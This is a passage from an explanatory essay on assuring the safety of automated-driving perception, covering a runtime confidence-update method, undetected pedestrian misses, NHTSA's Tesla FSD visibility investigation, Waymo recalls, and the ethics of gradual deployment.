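Herd and Heinemann's 2026 method automates the update. They test it in the CARLA simulator on a traffic cone detector, which is part of a function that recognises motorway construction sites. They set the initial belief in the claim about the detector's performance using its test recall of about 95.7% (2,334 cones found, 106 missed) and an uncertainty that they add by hand.

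During the drive, a monitor compares the detections in each frame with the cones actually present within a set distance. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses half or more of them. After every ten frames, the method updates the claim in two stages:

- It adds the ten results to the earlier evidence, which reduces the uncertainty.
- If there were violations, it moves part of the belief to disbelief. One violation in ten frames moves a twelfth.

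The second stage deliberately departs from ordinary Bayesian statistics. Herd and Heinemann want confidence to grow slowly while all goes well and to fall at once when something goes wrong. The table shows how strong the effect is if the calculation starts from the test counts alone, without the added uncertainty.

| Observed on the road | Belief with this method | Belief from adding up the counts |
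|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| Ten frames, no violation | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| Ten frames, one violation | 0.876 | 0.956 |
| 300 frames, one violation in every ten | 0.10 | 0.95 |

The updated belief is therefore an alarm and no longer an estimate of recall. How long the alarm lasts depends heavily on how much uncertainty the analyst adds by hand. If the analyst adds none, the belief takes about 440 violation-free windows of ten frames to recover from a single violation. If the analyst raised the initial uncertainty to 0.1, recovery would take two windows.

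Herd and Heinemann report a simulated scene in which the detector missed several cones, probably because they partly hid one another. Belief in the claim fell, then slowly recovered. In three longer comparisons, repeated violations reduced both belief in the claim and uncertainty about it, a stretch without violations strengthened the claim, and a short night drive left much of the uncertainty. The rule behaves as they intended, but they did not test whether low confidence predicts later failures.

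The monitor also counts frames, although the claim it updates is about recall, the proportion of cones detected. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never cause a violation, so confidence in its performance would rise. Frames with no cones also count as successes, so confidence grows while the car drives along an empty road. A developer could avoid both problems by counting individual cones and leaving out empty frames.

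Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that the thresholds may need extensive tuning, that continuous monitoring requires computing power, and that they treat successive windows as independent. The most serious obstacle to using the method on a road is that the monitor needs to know which cones are present. The simulator supplies this information, but a real car would have to rely on its sensors.

### Misses that leave no record

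A false detection often leaves a trace, because the car brakes for no visible reason. If the network misses a pedestrian and the car happens to pass safely, the log may look the same as it would on an empty street. Developers have three partial remedies for this problem.

| Remedy | What it can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Other sensors | A pedestrian whom radar detects and the camera network misses | A pedestrian whom both miss |
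| Later frames | An object that the network detects only when it is close, or loses for a few frames | An object that it never detects |
| Human review | Objects that every automatic check missed | Objects that the reviewer overlooks, and everything outside the sample |

Detectors often find an object in some frames and miss it in others, so later frames can reveal earlier misses. If the network detects a person in the second and sixth frames but not in between, software can mark the third to fifth frames as misses. This method is much better at revealing unstable detection than a complete failure to detect a certain kind of object, which is the more dangerous fault.

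Suppose a network misses 200 of 10,000 pedestrians. Radar detects 120 of the 200, and the network detects another 50 in later frames, so the log contains 170 misses, a rate of 1.7% instead of 2%. The error in the rate is small, but the log omits the 30 people whom neither the network nor the radar ever detected. If a person reviews a random tenth of the encounters, the sample will include about three of the 30, with roughly a 4% chance of including none.

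Human review works for misses as common as these. To check a limit of one in 5,000, a reviewer would need to examine about 15,000 random encounters without finding a miss, the same number as in the direct test before release. Automatic checks can reduce this work only if the developer knows how many misses the checks fail to catch, and the most direct way to estimate that number is to review a random sample.

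### A warning that came too late

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, is investigating a case in which a mitigation may have failed on the road. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that perceives the road only with cameras. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a monitor to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated.

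Relying on such a monitor assumes that it will detect glare, fog or dust whenever these seriously impair the cameras, and that it will warn the driver early enough to take over. NHTSA lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes of this kind, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

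A test that checks only whether the monitor recognised the fog might count an alert just before impact as a success. The safety argument also needs to include the time between the alert and the moment when the driver must act. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, asks for these intervals and for the visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise. It also asks for Tesla's definition of "regressions" and any comparisons of performance between versions.

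Tesla began developing an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. Nine crashes are too few to estimate how well the update works, and they include no cases in which a warning prevented a crash. But if the analysis is right, the update would have made no difference to the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, so it could not tell which version of the monitor a car was running when it crashed.

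Even the number of crashes is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. A developer who treated the absence of reports as evidence of safety would become more confident because crashes were missing from the records. In July, NHTSA also requested the monthly mileage in each driving mode, which it would need to calculate a crash rate.

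NHTSA's investigation of Tesla covers about 3.2 million vehicles. The documents describe concerns and an alleged defect rather than final findings, and they do not show what safety argument Tesla used internally. The investigation still illustrates why the claim "a monitor detects poor visibility" needs a time limit, a list of conditions and a version number.

### Widening the permitted conditions

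Burton argues that no assurance argument can be perfect at design time, and that developers should give a function more responsibility for safety as the evidence from the field improves. In practice, developers release a system in a few cars and a narrow set of conditions, then add cars and widen the conditions. Tesla began commercial service in Austin in September 2026 with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, and plans to expand gradually (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

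Starting with a small fleet limits the harm if the developer has underestimated how often the system misses pedestrians. Suppose the developer expected it to miss one in 50,000, but it misses one in 500. If each car has 20 relevant encounters a day and the developer takes a week to discover the problem, 100 cars would miss about 28 pedestrians, and 100,000 cars would miss about 28,000. This benefit depends on discovering the problem quickly, so misses that leave no record also weaken the case for gradual release.

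The evidence from one stage may say little about the next. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, started offering rides on freeways in late 2025, according to *Waymos Recalled Over Risk They'll Drive at Speed Into Freeway Construction Zones*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records what happened the following spring:

- On 11 and 19 April, cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones, six times in all. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures.
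- On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and into active construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving again.
- In June, it decided on a recall of 3,871 vehicles, began updating their software on the 16th and resumed freeway trips from the 25th.

Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, so the events can't all count as perception failures. They show how quickly a company that owns its cars can narrow the conditions in which they are allowed to drive, which is much harder for a manufacturer that has sold them. They also show that a restriction lifted after one remedy may have to be reimposed when the same hazard appears in another form. The recall report describes the software changes but includes no test results showing they were sufficient.

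A remedy needs field evidence that it works. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while the bus was still flashing its red lights (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)). In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy had worked, because most of the reported incidents had occurred after Waymo fully deployed it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix ...*. The recall concerns driving behaviour more than perception. The number of reports also doesn't by itself show that the remedy failed, because more cars and more public attention would each lead to more reports.

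### The risk to early users

Gradual release has an ethical drawback. The first passengers and the pedestrians around them face the risk while it is still poorly known, and much of the benefit of what developers learn goes to people who travel later. This is harder to justify for pedestrians, who can't agree to the risk as passengers can.

Starting with a small fleet reduces the number of people who may be harmed, but it does not answer the objection, because each passenger faces the same risk per journey as in a large fleet. Developers also cannot keep the fleet small until they have statistical proof. A hundred cars that each drove 200 miles a day would need about 38 years to cover the 275 million miles that RAND calculated would be needed to compare their death rate with that of human drivers.

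Shadow mode avoids most of this risk because the untested network does not control the vehicle. A supervising driver reduces it only if the driver knows when to intervene. NHTSA's letter suggests that drivers in the nine Tesla crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system or that they needed to act. Developers can also begin at low speeds, where a missed detection does less harm, and in the conditions where their test evidence is strongest.

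Waiting also does harm, since people will die in crashes that a safer system would have prevented. This is a good argument for releasing a system that is probably already safer than human drivers. It is a weaker argument for releasing one that developers only expect to become safer, because it would justify exposing the first users to almost any risk if enough people benefited later. The limit on acceptable risk should therefore apply to the people exposed at each stage, without counting improvements the developer expects to make later.
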